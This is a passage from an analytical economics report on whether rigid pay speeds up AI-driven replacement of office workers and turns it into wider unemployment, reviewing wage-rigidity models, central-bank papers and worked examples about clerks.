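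Changes in the mix of jobs probably account for part of the fall in starting wages. Azar and colleagues estimate an average fall of 5.8% for all new positions over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, but only 4.2% for junior positions, 2.5% for mid-level ones and 1.8% for senior ones. The overall average can't fall by more than the average for every rank unless the mix of ranks changes too. The samples differ slightly, but the figures suggest that new jobs in exposed occupations have shifted towards lower ranks, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that AI-adopting firms have cut junior hiring. Adjusting for recruits' education and experience barely changes the overall result. If people with the same experience now start in lower-ranked jobs, they lose pay even where the wage for each rank has not changed.

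ADP may show little change in pay because the comparison mixes all industries together, which could hide a fall in a few of them. Azar and colleagues found clear falls in information, finance and professional services but not in real estate, management or administrative services, and they did not study industries such as health and education. Firm size doesn't explain ADP's result, because its records lean towards large firms and Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls in pay at firms with more than 250 employees.

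The timing raises doubts about AI's role in any fall in pay. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes research finding that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and that the decline followed the rise in interest rates more closely. Higher interest rates could have weakened pay too. Azar and colleagues still found lower starting wages after removing nationwide changes in each occupation, but their comparison relies on small differences in the mix of specialised jobs that firms group under one occupation.

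The evidence suggests that pay in exposed office jobs has fallen by a few per cent relative to other work, mainly through smaller rises and lower starting pay for junior positions. The figures of 9–11% are less reliable because they come from one company's data on new jobs. ADP's data on workers who stayed in their jobs show pay moving in the same direction as the official statistics, but its data on new hires do not.

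### The data that would settle the question

According to the CNBC report that 凤凰网 summarises, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing proof yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group, although evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs is growing. But he expects that AI's effects in the United States may eventually appear more in pay than in employment, because workers there change jobs often and have a relatively weak safety net.

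People who can't afford a long search have to accept lower-paid work. Most of the studies above would miss these losses, because they compare occupations instead of following individual workers over time.

The best single dataset would be payroll records that follow both people and jobs from before 2022, list base pay and bonuses separately, and show when each employer began using AI. ADP's records already contain much of this information, but they would need a reliable measure of each employer's AI use and more small and new firms.

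With such records, researchers could compare what an employer pays for the same job before and after it adopts AI. They could also check whether hiring falls less at employers that had lowered starting pay in earlier downturns. If starting pay dropped sharply and employers still stopped hiring, beginners' work had probably lost most of its value. Researchers could also measure how much people lose when they leave exposed work, a loss that current estimates of wage compression leave out.

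## Does rigid pay speed up the replacement of workers?

Pay in office jobs exposed to AI seems to have fallen by only a few per cent relative to pay in other work. If the market-clearing wage has fallen further, people are now expensive compared with AI, and employers have more reason to automate. Rigid pay would then delay the adjustment and could also leave less work for people once it is over.

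### The wage brake

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), automation partly limits itself. When machines take over tasks, producing with labour becomes cheaper, so firms have less to gain from automating the next task and more to gain from inventing new tasks for people. In a plain-language brief of the same title (2018), they warn that this force may not be strong enough to keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance.

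Suppose three accounting firms are considering replacing clerks who each earn $50,000 a year with AI. The yearly cost of doing a clerk's work with AI, including setup, checking and corrections, differs between the firms because some keep tidier records.

| | Yearly cost of AI per clerk | Saving if clerks earn $50,000 | Saving if clerks earn $46,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $35,000 | $15,000 | $11,000 |
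| Firm B | $44,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Firm C | $48,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |

Firm A automates first. If its former clerks compete for other jobs and pay falls to $46,000, firm C keeps its clerks. If pay stays at $50,000, firm C automates too.

Inflation may later cut the clerks' real pay by the same 8%, but that might not bring firm C's jobs back. Suppose $12,000 of the AI's $48,000 yearly cost is a share of the setup cost. Once the firm has paid for setup, running the AI costs only $36,000 a year, so a clerk would have to accept less than $36,000 in today's money to win the job back. A few years of rigid pay can therefore cause a lasting loss of jobs.

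Falling wages delay automation for less time when AI gets cheaper faster, just as a pay cut to save a single job does. An 8% lower wage postpones automation by about nine and a half months if AI's full cost falls by 10% a year, but by only about six weeks if the cost halves every year. Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a case in which falling wages don't prevent full automation. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate every task.

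### Would flexible pay stop firms from automating too much?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that falling wages can't fully correct firms' incentives to replace workers. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff reduces spending on its rivals' products as well as its own. The firm keeps all the savings in labour costs but bears only part of the lost sales.

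Their model has several identical firms selling the same product. Each additional task is harder to automate than the last, and the integration cost measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Each firm chooses this share of tasks to automate:

firm's choice = (saving per task − demand loss per task ÷ number of firms) ÷ integration cost

If the firms acted together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole demand loss:

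joint choice = (saving per task − demand loss per task) ÷ integration cost

In one example, a worker costs 1 and AI costs 0.30, so each automated task saves 0.70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost pay. Each automated task therefore reduces demand by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With seven firms and an integration cost of 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although the firms' combined profit would be highest at 35%.

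Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then let the wage fall by half a percentage point for every point of automation. They report automation rates of 44% and 26% for this case. The other figures in the table follow from their formulas.

| | Pay fixed | Pay falls with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks each firm automates | 65% | 44% |
| Tasks the firms would automate together | 35% | 26% |
| Gap | 30 points | 18 points |
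| Wage, compared with the start | 100% | 78% |
| Workers' total income, compared with the start | 55% | 54% |

A gap remains because each firm automates until one more task would bring it no further gain. At that point, six-sevenths of the demand loss from another task would fall on the other six firms, so the firms have already automated more than is best for them as a group. A lower wage makes the demand loss smaller, but each firm still ignores the same fraction of it.

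Falling pay also raises the number of competitors needed before any firm automates, but in this example the threshold only rises from 0.5 firms to about 0.57, which makes no difference in an industry of seven. To stop all seven from automating, the wage would have to fall to about 0.32. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call that a Pyrrhic resolution, because workers would keep their jobs but earn barely more than the AI costs.

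Even so, fixed pay raises automation in the example by about half, from 44% to 65% of tasks. Workers as a group earn almost the same either way, much as the clerks did in the original example, but far fewer of them keep their jobs when pay is fixed.

The weakest step in the argument is the benchmark. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the automation rate that would be best for all the firms together by treating the wage as given, even though automation lowers it. Each firm's automation reduces the income of its rivals' customers, but it also lowers the wages those rivals pay their remaining staff. The proof includes only the first effect. If the benchmark includes both, the best joint rate in the example rises from 26% to 36%, and the gap between it and the rate firms choose separately shrinks from 18 points to 8. If workers spend only 30% of their income on the industry's product instead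 of half, the gap reverses, and the firms would choose 45% separately but 47% together. Their combined profit would then no longer be a reason to restrain automation, although workers would still lose from it.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. If they spent half of them on it, the formulas imply that firms would automate 61% of tasks when pay is fixed, still far above 35%.

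A bigger limitation is that the model covers only one industry. When bookkeeping clerks lose income, for example, most of the spending they cut would have gone to other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this makes the real problem larger than their model suggests. But once the loss of spending spreads across the economy, its size also depends on how central banks and governments respond, which the model leaves out. The model also covers only one period, so the share of lost income that workers replace can't rise as they retrain. If they eventually found better-paid work, the model would imply that firms automate too little.

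### Jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere

Rigid pay may also affect which jobs firms automate. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay a rent, meaning a premium over what the same worker could earn elsewhere. Employers may pay a rent to encourage effort, or because of union bargaining, licensing rules or norms. Rents don't include extra pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions.

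A firm saves most by automating the jobs with the highest wage premiums, even if society gains nothing. Suppose a clerk earns $54,000 but could earn and produce only $40,000 elsewhere, and AI can do the job for $46,000. The firm saves $8,000, while the clerk loses $14,000. The economy is $6,000 worse off because it spends $46,000 on AI to free a worker who adds $40,000 elsewhere. If the clerk's pay could fall to $45,000, the firm would have no reason to automate.

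The result holds only if wage premiums don't fully adjust. If workers and employers always agreed on an efficient deal, as Barro thought they would, firms wouldn't wastefully automate jobs that pay a premium. In the model, the premium is a fixed percentage of what the worker could earn elsewhere, so its dollar value falls when general pay does. Nominal rigidity could temporarily create a similar premium. If clerks still earn $50,000 after their market-clearing wage has fallen to $46,000, they earn almost 9% more than they could elsewhere.

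Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this effect by comparing US demographic groups with different exposure to automation between 1980 and 2016. If automation removes the jobs with high premiums, pay within an exposed group should fall most for people fairly near the top. They found the largest falls between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also found that exposed groups had moved out of jobs with signs of a premium, such as high pay compared with similar workers, few resignations and large pay losses after a layoff.

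The jobs that exposed workers lost had paid, on average, about 35% more than those workers' alternatives. The loss of these premiums accounts for a fifth of the exposed groups' relative fall in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but that the waste offset 60–90% of that gain.

These estimates depend on a difficult distinction between a wage premium and pay for skills that the data don't record. They also cover robots and older software. The losses since 2022 don't fully fit the theory, because they have fallen mainly on beginners, while long-serving staff are more likely to earn a large premium. High replacement costs may be protecting those staff for now, but as AI becomes able to do more of their work, employers could gain the most by replacing them.

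### When the threat of automation holds pay down

Automation can also affect pay before a firm buys any robots. In *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of their work, Leduc and Liu model firms that can fill a job with a person or a robot. An employer that could use a robot has less to lose if wage talks fail, so it can insist on lower pay. The same option makes posting a vacancy more valuable, because the firm can automate the job if it doesn't find the right person.

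The published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024), finds that this threat makes real wages more rigid. The threat grows in booms, when workers would otherwise win large pay rises, and fades in recessions, when their pay would otherwise fall more. Wages therefore move less over the business cycle, and unemployment and vacancies move more. This effect runs from automation to rigidity, the opposite direction to the wage brake.

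For the clerks, the threat of automation could partly make up for the lack of pay cuts. An employer that can automate can give smaller rises and offer newcomers less, and people may accept because they have seen other firms use AI. Real pay then falls gradually, which makes automation less attractive, but the fall is too slow to help much if the price of AI drops suddenly.

There is some evidence that the threat of automation lowers pay. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined a large US household survey with a measure of how easily machines could do each job. Workers earned less where the threat was greater, even when the machines had not been adopted, and experience in an occupation raised their pay by less. The effect on pay was larger where more workers belonged to unions, perhaps because union members had more above-market pay to lose.

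Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found a different pattern in German manufacturing, where the average worker receives 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs. Both results can be right, since Arnoud measured pay and Byambasuren measured the gap between pay and what workers produce. But they don't clearly show whether a strong union makes workers more or less vulnerable to the threat of automation.

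Research by Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi, summarised in National Affairs' *Real work*, offers less direct support. They found that inflation responded less to unemployment in US metropolitan areas that adopted more robots. They attribute this to the threat of automation keeping wages from rising as much when workers become scarce.

### When renegotiation can't save the job

Workers can lose their jobs to AI even when their pay can fall freely. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model a labour market in which people take time to find work and AI improves by learning from those who use it. An employer occasionally gets the chance to replace a worker with AI, and the employer and worker then renegotiate the wage. The employer replaces the worker only if the AI is worth more to the employer than the combined gain to both sides from continuing,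 so every job lost this way is an efficient separation.

Wang and Wong describe three possible long-run outcomes:

- AI never takes off, and employment stays as it was.
- AI improves up to a limit and replaces workers. Employment falls, although output per worker and starting pay rise.
- AI keeps improving without limit, but workers using it become so productive that employers keep them. Employment rises slightly, while workers may receive a smaller share of output.

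With figures chosen to match the US economy, the model produces the second outcome. Employment falls by 23%, about half of it within five years, and productivity rises by 366%. Pay is flexible throughout the model, so rigid wages cause none of the fall in employment.

The 23% is very uncertain. In the second outcome, AI stops improving when what it learns from the remaining workers only just makes up for its errors and ageing, which gives a simple formula:

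long-run employment rate = AI's error rate ÷ AI's learning rate

Wang and Wong set the error rate at 0.462 and the learning rate at 0.632. With these values, employment in their model falls from 95% of workers to 73%. They derive the learning rate from a setting used in training AI systems, and they quote a range for that setting from a tenth of their chosen value to ten times that value. Doubling the learning rate would reduce employment to 37%, and halving it would prevent AI from taking off.

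The model also assumes that AI costs very little. It sets the cost of replacing workers at 0.43% of output, which is businesses' spending on generative AI divided by total business sales. This figure is too low because total sales include those of firms that have replaced nobody. At a more realistic cost, AI would be only slightly cheaper than workers in more jobs, and a lower wage would save those jobs.

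Pay matters more in a version of the model where employers have much more bargaining power. The second and third outcomes are then both possible from the same starting point. In the third, employers use the threat of AI to negotiate lower pay and keep their workers, who then help AI to improve. Wang and Wong don't study rigid pay, but it would presumably make that outcome harder to reach.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) shows how much such results depend on their assumptions. In its simulation, AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people at 25 firms, and wages can't change. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70% as much as a person, but by 9.2 points when it costs the same. The rise is smaller with cheaper AI because firms expand and create more openings, some of which go to people. The parameters are stylised, and because wages are fixed, the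 simulation can't test whether wage cuts would slow replacement.

### Evidence from minimum wages and unions

The minimum wage offers a partial test of whether rigid pay speeds up the replacement of workers, because it stops pay from falling below a set level and sometimes raises it. If firms automate more when labour costs rise, jobs that machines can do should become rarer after the minimum wage goes up.

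In *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Aaronson and Phelan compared low-wage occupations after increases in US state minimum wages. Employment in jobs consisting mainly of routine mental tasks, such as cashier work, fell relative to other low-wage jobs, but they found no similar fall in routine manual jobs. The overall effect on employment was small in the short run because other low-wage work grew.

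*People versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used US household surveys from 1980 to 2015. A $1 increase in the minimum wage lowered the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were easy to automate by 0.43 percentage points. The study did not observe firms buying machines, so some employers may have cut these jobs without automating them.

These results suggest that expensive labour modestly encourages automation. They are an imperfect guide to clerks and programmers, who earn more than minimum-wage workers. A higher minimum wage also affects every low-wage employer in a state at once, whereas each accounting firm decides for itself whether to freeze its clerks' pay.

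Huetsch's comparison of US areas provides evidence on better-paid work. Areas with strong unions lost routine manual jobs sooner, but had lost only slightly more of them by 2020. This is consistent with rigid pay affecting when jobs are automated more than how many eventually are. However, unions also influence dismissals and working practices, so the difference may not come from pay.

### Where reliability matters more than pay

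For many tasks, mistakes cost far more than the AI system. Suppose a clerk earning $50,000 a year handles 10,000 invoices, AI software for the same work costs $3,000 a year, and each mistake the clerk would have avoided costs the firm $300. If the software makes such a mistake on 2% of invoices, using it costs $63,000 a year, and the firm keeps the clerk. At 1%, using it costs $33,000, and the firm replaces the clerk.

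The firm switches to AI once the error rate drops below about 1.57%. If the clerk's pay falls by 8%, to $46,000, the switching point moves to about 1.43%, so the pay cut protects the job only until the error rate falls by another 0.14 percentage points or so. Pay matters even less where a firm could lose its licence or its largest client over one serious mistake, because the firm may refuse to use AI unsupervised whatever the wage.

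The cost of integrating AI can matter as much as the wage. A firm may have to connect AI to old accounting software, clean up its records and decide who is responsible for errors. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven firms and fixed pay, a 10% lower wage would reduce the share of automated tasks from 65% to about 56%. Halving the integration cost would lead the firms to automate every task.

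## Does rigidity turn AI substitution into general unemployment?

When a few accounting firms replace their clerks with AI, most of those clerks can look for similar work elsewhere. That gets harder when firms across the economy automate at once. Economists who model such cases usually put a floor under money wages:

W(t) ≥ δ × W(t − 1)

W(t) is this year's wage, W(t − 1) is last year's, and δ is the lowest fraction of last year's wage that employers can pay. If δ is 1, wages can't fall at all. If it is 0.98, they can fall by up to 2% a year. A second condition links the floor to jobs:

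(N − L) × (W(t) − δ × W(t − 1)) = 0

N is the number of people who want to work and L is the number employed. One of the two brackets must be zero, so either everyone who wants work has it or the wage is at the floor. Unemployment occurs only when the market-clearing wage is below the floor.

In the original example, clerks' pay had to fall by 8%, from $50,000 to $46,000. If δ is 0.98, this takes five years. About 75 clerks who want work at the going wage cannot find it in the first year, 50 in the second, 26 in the third and 3 in the fourth. If δ is 1, 100 clerks stay out of work until inflation or rising demand lifts the market-clearing wage back to $50,000.

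The rule is stricter than actual practice, since a few employers do cut base pay by more than 2%. It also applies equally to new hires and current staff, so it overstates unemployment wherever starting pay can fall more easily.

### One interest rate for two sectors

Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) use the strictest version of the rule, with δ equal to 1, in the Bank of Canada staff paper *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. In their model, a sector with 30% of the economy's workers and spending adopts AI, and the rest of the economy doesn't. Workers and capital can't move between the sectors at first, and customers always spend the same share of their budgets on each. Changing prices is costly for firms, so prices adjust only part of the way.

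They study two kinds of AI separately. Augmentation makes workers better at the tasks they already do, while automation shifts some of those tasks to machines. Both reduce the demand for labour at first.

Augmentation reduces demand for labour because prices are slow to fall. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks and AI makes each of them 3% more productive. The firm needs about 97 to prepare the same number of accounts. If it lowered its price by about 3%, customers with a fixed budget would buy about 3% more accounts, and the firm would still need all 100 clerks. If it lowered its price by only 1%, it would need about 98.

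Automation reduces labour demand more directly. In the model, capital's share of tasks rises from 30% to 34%, so labour's share of costs falls from 70% to 66%. With wages and spending on the sector's products fixed, that alone would remove about 6% of the sector's jobs. Firms also compete for a fixed supply of capital, which drives up its price, so their costs rise even though each firm automated to save money. They pass on only part of the increase and temporarily accept lower profit margins, which limits the job losses to about 4%.

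Brault and colleagues sized the two changes so that each raises the AI sector's potential output by the same amount. The interest rate cuts in the table are their figures, and the other results follow from their equations.

| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the AI sector | Workers 3% more productive | Capital does 34% of tasks, up from 30% |
| Unemployment in the AI sector if interest rates don't change | 1.8% | 4.2% |
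| Unemployment in the whole economy if interest rates don't change | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Interest rate cut that restores full employment | 1.48 points | 3.34 points |
| Price rise in the other sector after that cut | 1.5% | 3.3% |

A central bank can get the unemployed back to work by cutting interest rates, because people and firms then spend more, but it can't choose where they spend. Most of the extra money goes to the sector without AI, where everyone already has a job, so it only raises prices there. Lowering overall unemployment by one percentage point adds about two points to inflation with either kind of AI. Automation is harder to deal with because it puts more people out of work.

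Rigid pay alone doesn't cause general unemployment in this model, since the job losses stay inside the AI sector. But a central bank could spread them if it insisted on stable prices. Automation raises prices in the AI sector even if interest rates don't change. To bring overall inflation back to zero, the central bank would have to raise rates, and people in the other sector would lose their jobs too.

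Overall inflation can also be misleading. Augmentation lowers prices in the AI sector, and if that sector makes up 70% of the economy, this offsets price rises elsewhere. The central bank could then restore full employment with inflation at or below zero. But if it doesn't cut rates, low inflation could make the economy look healthy while many people in the AI sector are out of work.

### How much depends on the assumptions

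If workers can change sectors freely, the interest rate cut needed after automation shrinks from 3.34 percentage points to 1.05, and the cut needed after augmentation from 1.48 to 0.44. Brault and colleagues conclude that retraining and help with moving would make the central bank's task easier. They also warn that low interest rates could delay necessary moves after automation by keeping people in jobs that their sector will not need in the long run.

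When capital can move, the cut needed after augmentation falls to 1.06 points, but the cut needed after automation rises to 4.09, because the AI sector draws capital away from the other sector and raises costs there.

If firms could change prices at once, augmentation would cause no unemployment, but automation still would. After automation, firms would pass on their higher costs in full and lose more sales, so the central bank would need to cut rates by 5.99 points, from the model's starting rate of about 4.2% to almost −2%.

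The assumption that AI drives up the price of capital is questionable. Data centres take time to build, but firms can add AI capacity over a few years, and the price of a given AI task has tended to fall. Brault and colleagues acknowledge that automation might lower costs if the supply of capital could expand quickly. Inflation would then be lower, but labour's share of costs would still fall, so cheaper capital wouldn't prevent the job losses.

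### When owners gain and workers spend less

Unemployment could become general if AI reduced spending across the economy. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and the owners of capital save much of their income. In their model, AI lets firms automate more tasks, which raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%.

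Suppose total income is 100 to begin with, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners' spending and firms' investment together stay at 40. Workers now receive and spend 57% of total income, so:

total income = 0.57 × total income + 40

Total income therefore falls to 93. Owners still get 40, but workers get 53 instead of 60. The economy could produce more than before, but it produces 7% less because nobody would buy the rest. The formulas imply that employment falls by about 13%.

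Each firm still gains by automating because other firms bear most of the lost sales, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of a single industry.

Lower pay wouldn't fix this slump. In the model, a fall in everyone's money wages lowers prices by the same percentage, so real wages and spending don't change as long as the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. In the Bank of Canada model, by contrast, the wage floor turns a fall in labour demand into unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf's simulations use a softer rule than a fixed floor, so money wages can fall, but only by about 1.4% a year even with employment 13% below normal.

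If the central bank instead keeps everyone in work, AI produces a boom, and in the long run potential output rises by 10% and workers consume more than before. But inflation rises early on, because real wages must fall at first and money wages are sticky. So both models predict an initial conflict between jobs and stable prices.

Later, workers' weaker spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank may be unable to cut rates far enough, and the economy stays depressed. Fornaro and Wolf's example makes this limit stricter than it would be in practice, because it doesn't let the real interest rate go below zero. With 2% inflation, a central bank that sets its nominal rate at zero has a real rate of −2%.

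They recommend employment subsidies, or equivalent cuts in labour taxes, to help with both problems. An 8% subsidy would lower the cost of employing a clerk from $50,000 to $46,000, while the clerk still received $50,000. In the original example, employers had jobs for 900 clerks at a cost of $50,000 each and for 980 at $46,000, so the subsidy would save 80 of the 100 lost jobs. The other 20 clerks would still be out of work, because all 1,000 want the job at $50,000. The subsidy would reduce employers' costs as a pay cut would, but without reducing workers' spending, and in the model the owners of capital pay for it.

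Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting a slump. Their example assumes the central bank doesn't respond to falling employment, which is unlikely, and the size of the fall in income depends on how much owners save. They also expect investment to raise spending in the early years if the central bank supports full employment.

### What central bankers expect

Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that lower interest rates may be the wrong remedy for unemployment caused by AI. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) argued that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean that the economy has spare capacity. In that case, cutting rates might add to inflation, so education and workforce policies may be better suited.

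The Bank of Canada model supports that warning when automation is confined to one sector. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, by contrast, the economy would have plenty of spare capacity and lower interest rates would help. A central bank facing higher unemployment would therefore need to know whether demand had fallen mainly for work exposed to AI or for almost everything.

The Federal Reserve is currently more worried about inflation. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) reports that the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point in September, after its preferred measure of inflation reached 3.4% in August, above its 2% goal. Cook said that building data centres may be adding to inflation in ways that won't fade quickly.

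In a speech that month, Cook also said there was limited evidence that AI was causing widespread disruption in the labour market. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Cook as saying that the central bank's tools are "too blunt to target narrow sectors". Cook was talking about rising prices for chips and software, but the same limit applies to job losses among clerks.

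Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, used to stress that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation. In November, he described three AI scenarios. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) says they were illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, growth speeds up and employment stays close to full. In another, growth is just as strong, but automation and frictions in the labour market push unemployment above its normal level. In the third, investments in AI disappoint, share prices fall and the economy then slows.

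Warsh didn't name wage rigidity as one of those frictions or say how interest rates should respond. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that many of Warsh's colleagues had signalled support for further rate rises, possibly as early as December. If exposed workers lost jobs in large numbers while inflation was still this high, the Federal Reserve would have little room to help them.

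Sarah Hunter, assistant governor of Australia's central bank, also said in November that AI had so far shown little sign of large effects on total employment in advanced economies. But she saw early signs of weaker hiring, especially of young people in occupations highly exposed to AI (reported in MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026)).

### What happened when Chinese imports grew

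Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists at the conference where Warsh spoke suggested white-collar workers may face a "China shock". The phrase refers to the rapid growth of Chinese imports from the 1990s onwards, which put many US factory workers out of work. The comparison is useful because the effects differed between places, so economists can contrast areas that faced a lot of Chinese competition with those that faced little.

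*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people in factory jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The unemployed share rose by 0.2 points, and the share neither working nor looking for work rose by more than 0.5. Factory wages did not detectably fall, but wages outside manufacturing did.

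Rigid factory pay would produce this pattern if the people who lost their jobs competed for other local work. However, the lowest-paid factory workers may have lost their jobs first, which would have pushed up average factory pay and hidden a fall in pay for the workers who remained.

Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez (2020), in *New-Keynesian Trade*, tested whether a wage floor could explain the job losses. When they added one to a standard trade model, it produced rises in local unemployment and non-employment that matched estimates from actual data. The model has no unemployment without the floor, so rigidity explains the whole increase within the model. But they chose the strength of the floor to fit the data, so the match shows only that rigid wages could have caused the unemployment. It doesn't rule out other causes, such as the time it takes to find a new job.

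They also found that the United States as a whole gained from the imports because goods became cheaper, but that rigid wages reduced that gain by a third to two thirds. Some states that would have gained with flexible wages ended up worse off.

AI may not follow the same pattern. Factory closures hit particular towns, where local shops also lost business because laid-off workers spent less. Bookkeepers and support agents work almost everywhere, and many exposed workers live in large cities with a wide choice of employers. But a factory worker could move to a place with little Chinese competition, while a bookkeeper may find firms in every city adopting the same software. AI could also spread faster than Chinese imports, which grew over more than a decade.

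### When displaced workers compete for other jobs

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) doubts that AI will cause persistent mass unemployment, but expects many affected workers to face falling wages and costly moves between jobs. Berger expects recessions to remain the main cause of rises in overall unemployment.

Mechanical switches made US telephone operators more likely to end up in lower-paid occupations. If enough displaced workers move into the same occupation, pay there may fall too.

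Suppose 60 of the 100 clerks who lost their jobs look for work as receptionists in a city where 1,200 receptionists earn $38,000 each. If receptionists' pay is flexible and employers hire 1% more receptionists for each 1% fall in pay, pay has to fall by about 5%, to $36,100, for all 60 to find work. Each former clerk earns $13,900 less than before. The 1,200 existing receptionists lose $1,900 each, about $2.3 million a year in total, even though AI does none of their work.

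This would also distort research on AI and pay. The remaining clerks still earn $50,000, so their pay has risen about 5% relative to receptionists'. A researcher who used receptionists as the comparison group could conclude that AI had helped clerks. If many displaced workers move into less exposed occupations, studies that use those occupations for comparison may therefore understate how much AI lowers wages.

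But receptionists' pay may also be rigid, since Hazell and Taska found rigid starting pay across a wide range of occupations. Displaced workers may then find flexible pay mainly in freelance work and commission jobs. If receptionists' pay stays at $38,000, employers have no reason to create 60 extra jobs. They might still hire some former clerks when vacancies come up, because the clerks have more office experience than other applicants. Then the people left without work would include applicants who had never worked in a job exposed to AI.

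## How should forecasts of falling wages allow for rigidity?

Economists who forecast AI's effect on wages usually assume that pay adjusts at once and that everyone who wants a job at the new wage gets one, so they are forecasting the market-clearing wage. If pay is rigid, a forecast of a 20% fall could overstate how much employers will cut pay, even if it is right about how much less the work is worth.

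### What the main forecasts assume

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into intelligence work, which people can do entirely on a computer, and physical work, such as building or classroom teaching. In its model, AI replaces people only in intelligence work. As it does, output grows, which raises wages, but more people move into physical work, which lowers them. In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall. The equations and parameter values imply that the wage peaks when AI does about 30% of intelligence tasks and is about 20% below that peak when AI does all of them.

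That fall depends on the amount of AI and other capital staying the same. Kording and Marinescu also simulate a stock of AI that doubles every six months or every two years, and wages don't fall in either case. They chose some of the parameters to illustrate a rise and fall in wages, and Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that the pattern "isn't a prediction".

In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers change sectors at no cost, and the wage always equals what an extra worker adds to output. Under these assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in intelligence work shrinks, so they suggest watching that share. If pay is rigid, job losses could shrink that share well before wages fall.

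*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform every task people can. Wages in the model depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some tasks always remain for people, the model's formulas imply that automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises wages by 2% a year in the long run. Wage growth increases with the rate of automation until that rate reaches 9% a year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse.

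They also simulate full automation within 20 years, where wages collapse before the end of that period, and within five years, where wages collapse after about three. With their parameter values, the wage after the collapse is about 64% below its starting level. In another scenario, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse, but harder tasks remain unautomated and wages start to recover around year nine.

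Actual pay could not fall that fast without deep cuts in nominal pay. With 3% inflation, a three-year freeze lowers real pay by only 8.5%. A freeze would take nine years to lower it by 23%, and by then the market-clearing wage in the burst scenario would already be recovering. Pay might therefore never come close to the forecast low, and the loss would be mainly in jobs.

Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that wages will eventually depend on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power to do a bookkeeping clerk's work costs $40,000 a year, a clerk who now earns $50,000 would eventually earn $40,000. How quickly this happens depends on what holds automation back. Pay changes gradually if computing power is scarce. But if it is plentiful and AI suddenly learns the last task that only clerks could do, their market-clearing wage drops at once,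 and rigidity matters far more.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could produce more by going back to the old methods, and in an efficient economy no such improvement is possible. But rigid pay can leave people idle who would work for less. Putting them to work would raise output, so the economy isn't efficient and Restrepo's argument no longer holds. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object instead that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation. They doubt that workers would necessarily gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

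Autor and Kausik expect further automation to raise average wages. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But average wages exclude people who have lost their jobs, so the average could rise even while many of them look for work.

None of these four forecasts includes rigid wages. Models that do include them, such as the Bank of Canada's, mostly predict unemployment rather than how wages will change over time.

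### How easily workers can change occupation

The effect of lower demand also depends on which other jobs workers can move to. IZA's *Understanding labor market adjustment in the age of automation* (2025) describes a model by Michael Böhm, Ben Etheridge and Aitor Irastorza-Fadrique that predicts how much lower demand changes pay and employment. Employment of doctors and teachers responds little to pay, so a change in demand mainly affects their wages. Employment in IT and administrative support responds more to pay.

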